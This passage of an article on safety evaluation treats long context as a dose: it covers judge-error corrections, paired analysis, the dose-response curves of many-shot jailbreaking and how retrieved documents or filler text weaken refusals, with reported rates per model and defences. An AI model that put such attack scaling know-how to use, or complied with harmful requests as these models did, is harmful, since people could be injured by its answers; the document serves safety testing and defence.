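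The tester can then report three outcomes for the harmful tasks: unwilling, unable and unsafe. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful tasks and 100 matched benign ones.

| Outcome | No added text | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling (refused) | 80 | 30 |
| Unable (failed without refusing) | 5 | 60 |
| Unsafe (carried out the harm) | 15 | 10 |
| Benign tasks completed | 95 | 35 |

The unsafe rate fell from 15% to 10%, mainly because the agent was failing more often in general. A curve of that rate alone would show an improvement, even though refusals fell by more than half. Among the tasks in which the agent either refused or did the harm, the unsafe share rose from 15 of 95 (16%) to 10 of 40 (25%).

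The unsafe rate is still the right response for estimating how much harm this version of the model would do. The unsafe share of tasks with a clear outcome better measures the model's willingness, but it is also biased, because the tasks an agent can still do in a long context are probably the easier ones. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either measure.

Some runs don't fit into one outcome. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started using its tools, and that for Grok 4 Fast this share grew with context length. An agent that gathers private information and then declines to post it has already done something harmful. A sensible rule is to classify each run by its worst step and count late refusals separately.

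### Errors made by the judge

When unsafe answers are rare, even an accurate judge can report several times the true rate. Suppose that 1% of answers are unsafe and that the judge detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) but also flags 2% of safe answers (its false-alarm rate). The rate it reports will be

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

= 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288

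or about 2.9%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would catch 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 safe ones. More than two-thirds of the failures it reports would be false.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. It turns the formula round:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

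In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, which is 1% again. The tester has to estimate the judge's two error rates from answers that people have also labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. If the judge flagged 2 of 100 safe answers, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. At the upper end, false alarms alone could account for all of the 2.9%. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled ones.

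Errors distort a benchmark dose less when they stay the same at every dose. With the judge in the example and a true background rate of 1%, a true extra risk of 10% would appear as 9.0%, so the estimated benchmark dose would be a little too high. Errors that change with the dose are more serious because they can produce a dose-response curve even when the true rate is constant. If the true unsafe rate stayed at 1% but the judge's false alarms rose from 2% to 5%, the reported rate would double to almost 6%.

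Several studies suggest such changes can happen. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three models to pick out the harmful sentences from lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and found that they missed more as the lists grew. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to the answers being compared. It measured the resulting bias at 0.547 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for stronger ones, so stronger judges were less biased but still affected.

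An automatic judge's accuracy depends on more than the length of the text. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared judges with human experts on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. With no scoring guide, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts on 78% of content comparisons for scientific surveys but only 46% for clinical reviews. In safety tests, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed with the model, the topic and how testers had tried to elicit harm, and was often close to chance. Its human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, and these are probably harder to judge than a typical set.

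A tester can avoid part of the problem by hiding the added context from the judge, as Hadeliya and colleagues did. This is especially important if the judge is a guardrail classifier, since *LongGuard* found that these miss much more in long inputs. But the judge still has to read the model's answers, which may become longer, vaguer or less coherent as the dose rises. People should therefore label a sample of answers at low, middle and high doses. The sample needs to include answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, or it can't show how many unsafe answers the judge missed.

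### Stable averages and unstable answers

Even with a perfect judge, an average can hide large changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard benchmarks. They tested eight models, asking each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, spread over ten different samples of nonsense. For each question i, they calculated the change in accuracy:

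Δᵢ = accuracy with added text − accuracy without it

The average of Δᵢ shows whether the model got better or worse overall. The average of |Δᵢ|, called instability, shows how much the results for individual questions moved in either direction.

GPT-4.1 answered 78.0% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The nonsense changed its average by 0.0 points because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Its instability was 4.3 points, and its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The instability figures exclude the estimated variation from random sampling alone.

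Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show that refusals behave the same way. But the same cancellation could easily happen in a safety test. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests with no added text, and to 10 of 100 with 50,000 tokens added. The rate is the same, but if six of the original ten requests now get refusals and six others now get unsafe answers, the added text has changed the outcome for 12 requests and made the model less safe for the people who made six of them.

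The tester needs a paired analysis, which counts the requests that went from safe to unsafe and those that went from unsafe to safe. The difference between the two counts gives the change in the overall rate, and their sum is the number of outcomes that changed. Pairing can also make a real effect easier to detect. If 12 of 100 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe, raising the unsafe rate from 10% to 20%, the standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, gives a p-value of about 0.01. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives about 0.05.

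A tester can't assume that the requests most affected by context in one model will be the most affected in another. On MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.00 between different models' changes on the same questions. The affected questions also changed with the dose. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of nonsense had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000, so testing only the requests that failed at a low dose could miss most of the failures at a high one.

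Some flips will happen even with no added text, because a model's output is partly random. A request with a 50% chance of an unsafe answer will give different outcomes in half of all pairs of runs. To find how many flips to expect from chance alone, the tester should run the zero-dose condition at least twice and count the flips between those runs.

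## How safety falls with repeated examples of harmful compliance

Examples of harmful compliance have the best-characterised dose-response curve of any kind of text that testers have added to a model's context. The dose is the number of examples, and the response is either the share of harmful requests that the model then answers or the log-probability of a harmful answer. Earlier studies had shown that a few examples could weaken refusals in short prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of examples, which the longer context windows of 2023 had made possible.

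### Rates at each dose

The main test used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, and harmful requests in four categories. Each prompt contained some number of examples of harmful compliance (the dose), followed by a new request. The new requests were the same at every dose. A classifier counted the harmful answers. It had agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
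|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With 8 examples or fewer, Claude 2.0 gave almost no harmful answers, and the few in the table could be classifier errors. A test that stopped at 8 examples would have given the model a nearly perfect score. Anil and colleagues say that 5 examples had no effect and 256 had a consistent effect, though this table ends at 205.

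The paper reports no plateau in these rates, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, but this holds for only three of the four categories. In the fourth, discrimination, the rate rose by only 3 points between 128 and 205 examples. With a few hundred requests, a rise that small can't be distinguished from no change.

Because the background rate is close to zero, a 10% extra risk means a harmful response rate of about 10%. The rates pass that level between 16 and 32 examples for deception and illegal goods, and between 32 and 64 for the other two categories. A proper benchmark dose would need a fitted curve and a group with no examples, which the table lacks.

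Some safety behaviours failed after far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half of its answers after about 8 examples of insults, and in more than 90% after 256. On yes/no questions that test for psychopathic attitudes, all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) gave the harmful answer almost every time once the context held more than 128 examples.

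Adding examples also lengthens the context, so length could cause part of the effect. One comparison suggests that length isn't the whole cause. When the request was about deception and all the examples came from the discrimination category, the examples had little effect, even though they also lengthened the context. However, Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples sometimes have effects similar to those of harmful ones.

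### A power law for log-probabilities

Anil and colleagues also measured the log-probability of harmful answers written in advance. They worked with the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed. A lower NLL means a more likely answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

mean NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and the other three symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

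- C is the height of the curve above its floor at one example, since n^(−α) equals 1 when n is 1.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the part above the floor by 2^(−α), so if α is 0.5, four times as many examples halve it.
- K is the floor, the value that the curve approaches as n grows without limit. If K is 3, the implied probability never rises above e^(−3), or about 5%, however many examples the context holds. If K is 0, it approaches 100%.

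When K is 0, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot, so it is easy to see whether a defence has shifted the line or changed its slope.

An invented case with C = 6, α = 0.5 and K = 0 shows the difference. At 4 examples the mean NLL is 6/√4 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%. The table also gives the results of doubling C and of halving α.

| Examples | C = 6, α = 0.5 | C = 12, α = 0.5 | C = 6, α = 0.25 |
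|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.25% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 64 | 47% | 22% | 12% |
| 256 | 69% | 47% | 22% |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach any given level. Each row has four times as many examples as the one above, so the second column is the first moved down by one row. Halving α has no effect at one example but a large effect at high doses. With α halved, the model would need 65,536 examples instead of 256 to reach 69%.

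Each percentage in this table is e to the power of minus the mean NLL, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of particular answers, not a harmful response rate. A geometric mean is very sensitive to small values. If one request has a 90% chance of getting its harmful answer and another has a 0.01% chance, the ordinary average is 45%, but the geometric mean is about 1%.

The gap is much larger for long answers because the NLL adds up over every token. At 64 examples, the NLL for Claude 2.0's answers in the four harm categories was still in the hundreds. An NLL of 400 implies a probability of about one in 10¹⁷⁴, yet with 64 examples the model answered 14–37% of the requests harmfully, in its own words. The invented case is closer to the yes/no questions, which have one-word answers.

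The formula also has no value at zero examples, where n^(−α) is infinite. An appendix to the paper offers a variant that does:

mean NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This bounded power law equals C + K when n is 0 and begins to fall noticeably as n approaches the constant n_c. It fit the data better at low doses. Because it is defined at n = 0, it can also include the control group in a dose-response study.

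### Where a power law might come from

Examples of harmful compliance seem to work through ordinary in-context learning. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws in six tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to harm. If the same mechanism produces both, a developer may find it hard to stop a model from learning harmful patterns without also making it worse at learning useful ones.

Anil and colleagues also showed how a power law could arise in a simplified model. In this model, one attention head averages a signal from each of the n examples, and the answer depends smoothly on that average. Each signal is a fixed value plus a random error. Positive and negative errors cancel on average, so their direct effect on the expected answer is zero. The remaining effect depends on the squared error of the average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The probability of a harmful answer therefore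 approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not test whether real models work this way.

### What safety training changed

The study's most worrying result is that Anthropic's usual training, both on written answers and through reinforcement learning (which makes high-scoring answers more likely), did not lower the exponent. As training progressed, the NLL of harmful answers rose at every number of examples tested. Training therefore raised the starting NLL, meaning its value at the lowest doses. This term is clearer than "intercept", which the paper's text and one of its captions use with opposite signs.

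In the invented case, this is like moving from C = 6 to C = 12. With 4 examples, the implied probability would fall from 5% to 0.25%, a twentyfold reduction. With 256 examples, it would fall only from 69% to 47%. Such a defence might be enough for a model with a short context window, which limits the dose. But a later version with a window four times as long could lose the whole benefit.

Anil and colleagues then trained a model to resist these prompts. Each training prompt contained up to 10 compliance examples and was followed by a harmless answer to the final request. When they tested the model with up to 30 examples, the starting NLL had risen again, but the exponent had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result. Training also didn't significantly raise K. A higher K would have limited the harm at any number of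 examples.

Reinforcement learning may have shifted the NLL without changing safety, by changing how evenly the model spreads probability over its possible answers. The researchers imitated this effect by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls that spread. The resulting shift was small compared with the shift from training.

### Larger models

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach a given NLL and had larger exponents. Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models might be more vulnerable. This would fit the link to in-context learning, which larger models are often better at.

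The evidence in their own appendix is less consistent. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they fitted a formula that adds a term for model size:

mean NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

N is the number of parameters, and the second term replaces the floor K, so a larger model has a lower floor but the same exponent α_n. The formula fitted a test of truthfulness and one of school mathematics well, but not the questions about psychopathy. So size seems to change the exponent on some tasks and only the floor on others.

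### Two rival curves

A power law describes the data without assuming much about why the model changes its behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, began with a theory and derived a curve from it. Suppose a model can act as either a complying or a refusing assistant. It gives complying a starting probability ρ, called the prior, and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each example. Let P₊ be the probability of a compliance example from a complying assistant, and P₋ the probability of one from a refusing assistant. After n examples,

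odds of complying = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (P₊/P₋)^n

The probability that the next answer is harmful is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two kinds of assistant:

P(harmful) = [ρ P₊^(n+1) + (1 − ρ) P₋^(n+1)] / [ρ P₊^n + (1 − ρ) P₋^n]

With no examples, this formula gives ρP₊ + (1 − ρ)P₋, which is small in a well-trained model. As the number of examples, n, grows, the result approaches P₊. Arora and colleagues also multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, because a real example can carry more or less evidence than the simple theory assumes.

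Under this law, lowering the starting odds of compliance adds little protection against repeated examples. Suppose the odds of complying begin at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. They are about even after 10 examples and about 1,000 to 1 after 20. If training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1 million, a thousandfold improvement in a test without examples, the model still reaches about even odds after 20 examples, only 10 later than before.

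Arora and colleagues fitted their law to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the probability of complying still approached 100%. This agrees with the finding on Claude 2.0 that training moves the start of the curve. In their experiments with small models trained on artificial data, light training mostly changed the prior, but heavier training also lowered P₊ for the unwanted behaviour. The Llama result may therefore partly reflect how little computing power goes into safety training.

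Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the Bayesian framework but dropped the assumption that each example adds the same amount of evidence. In logarithms, Bayes' theorem becomes a sum:

log odds of complying = log odds at the start + evidence from the examples

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. But the power law implies that the NLL of the nth example, measured above its floor, is about A n^(−α), where A is a constant. Bigelow and colleagues take this as a guide to how much evidence each example adds. Adding it up over N examples gives approximately

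A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α)

They write γ for the constant A/(1 − α) and b for the starting log odds, so that

P(harmful) = σ(b + γ N^(1−α))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function, or sigmoid. The probability reaches 50% when the two terms cancel, at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5, then N* is (6/0.75)² = 64. If training doubled b to −12, N* would rise to 256. A safer starting point therefore multiplies the number of examples needed, as in the power law, rather than adding to it, as in the Bayesian law.

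### Telling the curves apart

The three curves can match in the middle of the range but differ at both ends. In this invented comparison, each has a probability of 0.25% at its lowest defined dose, passes through 50% at 64 examples, and has a ceiling of 100%.

| Examples | Power law | Bayesian law | Sigmoid in N^(1−α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.27% | 0.5% |
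| 4 | 5% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 24% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 64 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 71% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At 16 examples the predictions range from 1.1% to 24%, so the choice of curve strongly affects the benchmark dose at 10% extra risk. A tester who has measured only from 32 to 128 examples could fit all three curves and get very different estimates. The most informative extra doses are zero, a few between 1 and 16, and at least one several times higher than the halfway point.

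Plotting the data in different ways also helps tell these laws apart. The log odds of complying rise linearly with the number of examples under the Bayesian law, but more and more slowly under the sigmoid of Bigelow and colleagues. The power law predicts a straight line on a log-log plot of the NLL above its floor against the number of examples.

Claude 2.0's log odds of giving a harmful answer rose less per added example as the number of examples grew. In the deception category, the log odds rose by about 1.3 between 16 and 32 examples, but by only about 0.6 between 64 and 128, although the second step added four times as many examples. The other three categories show the same slowing.

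That doesn't refute the Bayesian law, because these rates are averages over many requests. Suppose half the requests switch from refusal to compliance at 10 examples and the other half at 200. Each request switches suddenly, but the average rises to 50%, stays there, and then rises again. If the switching points are widely spread, the average rises gradually. Toxicologists have the same difficulty when animals differ in their tolerance. The remedy is to repeat each request several times at every dose and fit curves to individual requests as well as to the average.

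Direct comparisons of fit haven't established which formula is best either. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All four formulas had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A logistic curve in the logarithm of n had the lowest average error. It has the same form as the Hill curve, here applied to the NLL.

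The Bayesian law extrapolated better, at least with small models trained on artificial data. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the doses and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law and 11.4% for the bounded version. They argue that the averaging model behind the power law must be wrong, because it doesn't level off at low doses, and curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. They don't claim that language models are Bayesian, since other formulas fit about as well.

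Bigelow and colleagues report a closer fit for their sigmoid. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on yes/no questions about five personas, three of them harmful, with 0 to 128 examples. The sigmoid's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and correlations were nearly as high for two other models of similar size. However, the held-out data covered the same numbers of examples as the fitted data and differed in how strongly the researchers had also steered the model's internal activity, so this does not test whether the curve can predict results at higher doses from those at lower ones.

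### Attempts to flatten the curve

The finding that training can't change the slope has at least one exception. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 texts. Some contained 8 or more examples of harmful compliance, or examples of an assistant insulting the user, followed by a proper answer to the last request. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities. They also tested input sanitisation, in which a product strips the user's text of the special markers that separate speakers' turns.

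The slope, measured as the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token, changed after training. A negative slope means that harmful answers become more likely with more examples. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. For two of the three sets of harmful requests, it was slightly positive after training, and for the third it was −0.011, which is flatter than before but still negative. Sanitisation alone also flattened the curve for harmful requests, but not for insults.

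The answers themselves improved even more clearly. At the highest dose (28 examples in one set and 48 in the others), two judge models rated 21–97% of answers as inappropriate before training, depending on the set, and 0–4% after training.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where that of Anil and colleagues had not because they used substitutes for the standard markers in half of the training texts with harmful or insulting examples. The range of doses may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48. Safety could hold steady over the doses used in training and still fall at higher ones.

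They worked within a limit of 8,192 tokens, so they did not test higher doses. For the set where the slope remained negative, they projected that the retrained model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The slope is also ambiguous, because a straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale becomes flatter if α falls or if the floor K rises. Either change would be an improvement, but a higher floor would limit the harm at any dose, while a smaller exponent would only slow its growth.

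The retraining had few side effects. The model learned a new task from examples just as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests. In ordinary long conversations, though, judges preferred the original model's replies in side-by-side comparisons, by 53% to about 20% in one set.

Developers can also change the context without changing the model. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after prompts containing 205 examples of harmful compliance, and the harmful response rate fell from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start reduced it only to 54%. The warning remained effective at every dose they tested, but they had not yet measured whether it made the model less useful.

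### Newer models

All of these curves come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers rose at every step in all seven.

These dose-response curves don't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the examples also contained adversarial perturbations, small alterations meant to weaken a model's safeguards. The baseline was also high, with models giving harmful answers to between 11% and 42% of requests when shown no examples, depending on the model and the type of input. The results show that recent models still respond to repeated examples, but they can't be compared directly with the rates for Claude 2.0.

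Zhang and colleagues derive a Bayesian formula in which each harmful example adds the same amount to the log odds that the model is in a harmful mode. In their data, however, the first four examples raised the log odds of a harmful answer by more than the next four did, in every model and with every type of input. This looks more like the sigmoid of Bigelow and colleagues, in which each further example adds less evidence. It could also mean that the rate of harmful answers was approaching a ceiling below 100%, which Zhang and colleagues' formula allows for.

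Model size had a different effect here than in the Claude 2.0 family. Among the four Qwen3-VL models (2 billion to 30 billion parameters), the larger ones gave fewer harmful answers at every dose. However, the two studies measured different things, and a larger model can have a lower rate of harmful answers throughout the tested range even if its curve rises faster.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the mix of harmful and harmless examples while keeping the total at eight. With two harmful and six harmless examples, most rates were close to those with no examples. In their formula, harmless examples count as evidence for the safe mode, so the dose depends on the number of each kind in the context.

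Their defence, based on the same idea, uses a separate detector to estimate the risk of each input and adds harmless examples when the risk is uncertain. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut harmful answers from 53–59% to 24–28%, while the model's average score on ordinary tests fell only from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding harmless examples to every input reduced harmful answers only to 36–42% and lowered the score to 70.3. Part of the difference may come from the detector, which also lets the system refuse the riskiest inputs.

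## How safety changes with harmless documents and filler text

Zhang and colleagues' defence adds harmless examples to make a model safer. Most harmless text enters a context for other reasons, such as a search tool fetching a web page or a user uploading a report, and studies disagree about its effect. In some, a single harmless passage made models less safe. In another, models were safer with unrelated documents than with none. In yet another, meaningless text reduced safety as much as examples of harmful compliance did.

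### Five passages from Wikipedia

An and colleagues tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,592 harmful questions. They asked each question without documents and again with the five Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked as the best matches. The dose was small, since five passages could total little more than 1,000 tokens. The instructions were nearly identical, but those without documents told the model to use only its own knowledge, and those with documents told it to use only the passages.

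Eight of the 11 models behaved very differently when given the passages, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, an extra risk of 8.9%, which is close to the usual benchmark of 10%.

The passages were rarely the source of the unsafe answers. An and colleagues checked them with two language models and by hand, and found a harmful answer in the passages for only 5.3% of the questions. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models tested.

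| Model | No passages | Only safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same background rate, so they would have looked equally safe in a test without documents. With safe passages, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers about 11 times as often as Claude. The last column is a less fair comparison, because most of the unsafe passages came up in questions about malware, a topic on which Llama-3-8B was already relatively weak.

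Gemma-7B seems to have become slightly safer, but An and colleagues think it was just bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions when given passages that contained the answers. No other model refused more than 4.7%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after receiving safe passages. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage about why people deny climate change and how to respond into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added harmful details it had learned in training, despite instructions to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't cover summarising sources, so a model doing that task is less likely to refuse when it should.

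Some of the increase could also come from errors by the judge, Llama Guard 2, which agreed with a second judge on 85% of answers. Llama-3-8B refused nearly everything when it had no passages, and refusals are easy to judge. With passages, it gave more real answers about sensitive subjects, and the judge may have wrongly flagged some of them as unsafe.

An and colleagues did not test harmful questions with unrelated passages, so their results can't show whether models became less safe because of the passages' topic, the extra length or the instruction to answer from documents.

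### Relevant and unrelated text

*RAG-Safety-Bench* tested the effect of the documents' topic separately. It asked five open models (7 billion to 14 billion parameters) 346 harmful questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Each model was given each question with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three guardrail classifiers flagged it.

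Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. With on-topic documents, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4-14B was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen wrote that the on-topic documents didn't contain the information, then gave harmful instructions anyway. With random documents, it wrote only that the information wasn't there.

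Random documents may have looked so protective because they led models to refuse for lack of information rather than unwillingness. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that such refusals generally became more common as the documents became less relevant. With no documents, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the subject was harmful. With random documents, it replied that the documents were about gardening and didn't mention the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second doesn't show that the model would have refused if it had found the answer.

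The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. On questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of answers and ShieldGemma 0.2%. But the judges mostly agreed on which conditions were safer, so the order of the conditions is more reliable than the exact rates. Automatic sorting of refusals by reason matched human labels 85% of the time.

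In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with longer texts. Their benchmark pairs 1,543 harmful instructions with web documents averaging 5,424 words. For 400 of the instructions, they compared four conditions: no context, random words, documents about a different safety problem, and the original documents. The last three were the same length. All four models they tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 families, were least safe with the original documents. Random words had about the same effect as documents about a different safety problem.

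For the Llama models, however, the type of text made little difference. On the full benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe answers fell from 74.2% without documents to 13.4% with them. If random words lowered safety nearly as much as relevant documents did, much of that fall must have come from adding long text of any kind.

The scoring exaggerates these falls. Lu and colleagues put the instruction before the documents in one run and after them in another, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. Each case with documents therefore had two chances to fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 89.9% without documents. If the documents had no effect and its two answers were independent, it would pass both runs 80.8% of the time, close to its actual score of 77.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 55%, so the scoring explains only part of its fall to 13.4%.

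*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a document's topic matters. The study gave agents 320 harmful requests, each with a web page to fetch and use. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, the average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an unrelated page. The request's wording and the tool were the same for both kinds of page, so neither can explain the difference.

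Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average score to 2.25, with increases in seven of the eight models. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words in such pages, the models went back to refusing. The harmful details in the answers were often absent from the pages. This suggests that reading about a topic, even in a warning, makes a model more likely to use what it already knows about it. These pages had much smaller effects on commercial models, at 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, though 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

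Although these results seem to conflict with *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where on-topic documents made only some models less safe, Qwen-2.5-7B was the most sensitive in both studies of the three models they share. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, relevant pages raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 1.48 points, compared with 0.44 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The kind of request may explain much of the remaining difference. *RAG-Safety-Bench* asks for specific facts, and models seem to stop relying on their own knowledge when they have documents to consult. Gemma-3-12B gave the correct harmful answer to 25.7% of questions with no documents, but to 8.7% with on-topic documents that didn't contain the answer. Nawal and colleagues' requests include open-ended tasks, such as writing a threat, which a model can do without finding any particular fact.

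### One document or many

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that "safety degradation is largely independent of retrieved context itself". Their experiment tested something narrower than this conclusion, which, taken literally, contradicts the evidence that topic matters.

Yu and colleagues first let five models search Wikipedia. Refusals fell for every model on both sets of harmful requests, by 7 to 29 percentage points. To find out why, they built three versions of an agent from Llama-3.2-3B. One retrieved a single document, another ran four searches that each returned up to 10 documents, and the last ran the same number of searches with better search terms. On a separate fact-checking test, the better terms raised the share of needed documents the agent found from 16.8% to 49.7%. Most of the loss of safety appeared with the single document,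 and more documents and better searches made little further difference.

The experiment therefore varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, but not whether the documents were relevant. Every search was related to the harmful request, so even a poor one probably returned pages on roughly the right topic. Adding the first document also turned an ordinary model into an agent with instructions to search and answer. Yu and colleagues list those instructions as a possible cause. The instructions are unlikely to be the whole cause, because Nawal and colleagues found almost no effect when an agent fetched an unrelated page. When they pasted relevant pages into the prompt without a tool, the average score was still 2.47, compared with 2.66 with the tool.

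The finding about quantity is more useful for a dose-response study. An and colleagues also saw a change with one passage, and the rate of unsafe answers kept rising as they added more. Both results fit a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, sooner in some models than in others.

Lu and colleagues found both patterns when they varied length directly. They took 200 cases with long documents, ranked each document's paragraphs by relevance, and built contexts of different lengths from the most relevant ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. The Llama-3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. Since the most relevant paragraphs came first, GPT-4o's plateau shows only that adding less relevant text has little effect. Adding more text as relevant as the first 500 words might still have an effect.

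A study that starts at five documents could miss the steepest part of such a curve. The lowest doses should be smaller than one document, perhaps a sentence or a paragraph. Nawal and colleagues tested one smaller dose by replacing the web pages with summaries, and the average score was still 0.58 points higher than with no page.

### Curves that rise, fall and rise again

Kim and colleagues tested much larger doses, up to 128,000 tokens, on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In their main experiments, the rate of unsafe answers peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near 128,000. A curve with this shape could cross the 10% extra-risk level at three different doses.

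Total length mattered more than the number of examples. Contexts with a few long examples and contexts with many short ones gave similar curves when plotted against tokens. The number of examples mainly changed when the fall began. This suggests that tokens are the better unit of dose for these models, whereas Anil and colleagues found a power law in the number of examples.

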